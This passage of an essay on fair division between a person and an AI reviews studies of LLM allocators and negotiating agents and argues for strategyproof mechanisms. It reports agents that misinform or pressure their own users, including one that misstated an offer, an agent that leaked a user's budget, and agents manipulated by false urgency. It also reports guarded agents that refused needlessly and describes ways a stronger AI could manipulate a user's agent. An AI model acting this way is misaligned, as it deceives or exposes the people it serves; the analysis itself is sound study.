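H and A could also ask a language model to divide the goods. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked three models to allocate indivisible goods fairly, given each person's values for the goods. They compared the models' allocations with those that maximise the product of everyone's values.

| Divider | Total value, as a share of the maximum | Closeness to envy-freeness up to one good |
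|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Product-maximising rule | 86% | 100% |

A score of 35% in the last column means that someone valued their own share only 35% as much as another person's share, even after one good was removed from the other person's share. The models tended to give goods to whoever valued them most, even when this left someone else with very little. They came closer to the fairness standard on real problems from Spliddit, where everyone's values had the same total.

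Describing the goods as a dead parent's heirlooms or a company's machines made little difference, but GPT-4o and Gemini followed the standard more consistently when Cookson and colleagues presented it as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods. These models are from 2024 and had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so newer ones may divide goods differently.

A mediator that maximises total reported value would be dangerous for H. If reports don't have to add up to 100, A can get everything by exaggerating. Even if they do, A can outbid H for particular goods. Suppose H values X, Y and Z at 40, 35 and 25. A can report 38, 36 and 26 and get both Y and Z, leaving H with only X, worth 40 points. Adjusted Winner would have been a better choice because it guarantees H at least 50 points if H reports honestly.

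### Giving the human side its own agent

H could respond to a stronger A by getting its own AI agent. The agent could do calculations that H would find difficult and build a model of what A wants. With a good model, H could get up to 80 points as the cutter instead of 50. But an agent that tries to outwit A can also lose points, as in Adjusted Winner when each side reports the other's values as its own and both end up with 35.

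In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered AI help to 243 people in a three-player trading game with private values. Depending on the round, a model could suggest moves, comment on the player's own plan or make the move itself. In an earlier experiment, groups without help had achieved 54% of the possible gains. Groups that could let the model move for them achieved about 8 percentage points more, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other kinds of help made no clear difference, partly because people changed or ignored the model's suggestions. For future games, 44% wanted the model that suggested moves, while 19% wanted the one that moved for them.

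All three players had access to the same help, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can protect someone from a stronger opponent. It mostly suggests that H may not benefit from good advice if H insists on revising it.

The agent must also learn H's values. One of the agents in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which was a good guess about his tastes but a less useful purchase. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had to ask a user, played by another language model, about their preferences with agents that received the preferences in writing. Across seven games, the agents that consulted a user got 13.7% more on average. In the two games about dividing several goods, consulting made no significant difference, even though those agents had started without the user's values.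 This suggests that learning the values of a cooperative user may not be the hard part, at least in small games.

Making agents loyal to their users looks harder. Pan and colleagues found that agents misinformed or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. In one game, an agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. This behaviour was unrelated to how well the user did, so H couldn't detect it from the result alone.

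*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers mostly train and test agents to help the person they are talking to. In a negotiation, that person may be the opponent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), earlier attempts to make agents more guarded through instructions and training reduced leaks but increased unnecessary refusals.

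### What a strategyproof mechanism changes

H's agent needs much less ability under a strategyproof mechanism. It doesn't have to predict A's report or look for a profitable lie. It only has to state H's values, and under the one-good menu it only has to name H's favourite good. Leaks also matter less, because A can't use H's values to improve its own report. (It could still use them in a later division, or to bundle the goods to its advantage.)

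However, the mechanism cannot detect whether the agent has reported H's values faithfully. Suppose A persuades H's agent to report that H wants only X. Under the quadratic rule, H's share falls from 54.5 points to 45, and A's rises from 54.5 to 74.5. A could not have gained by lying about its own values, but it gains 20 points from a lie about H's. H might not find the report suspicious, because X is H's favourite.

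The one-good menu leaves less room for this. H can easily check which good its agent has named, and in the running example A also does best when H names X. H could even submit the report without the agent, since there is nothing to calculate.

### A much larger gap in ability

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were small. The weaker agents could usually understand an offer and walk away from a bad one. We have no measurements of what happens when one side is far more capable than the other, so extending a price difference of 2% or 14% to that situation would be guesswork.

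H's guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because a simple program can compare two piles using H's values or refuse any share worth less than 50. Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic check on profits for weaker models. But to claim part of the surplus in cut-and-choose, H's agent needs to know something about A's values, and a much more capable A could probably conceal or misrepresent them.

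A large gap could also undermine the loyalty of H's agent. *Loyal Agents* reports that GPT-5.5 changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about what the user could afford. A more capable A might find better ways to influence H's agent, including ones that neither H nor the agent would recognise.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that unequal agents could become a new source of inequality between people. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to remedy this by giving everyone a basic agent or by letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could help when both sides are people who can choose their agents. It would help H much less if A is itself the most capable system available, because H then has no equally capable agent to send.
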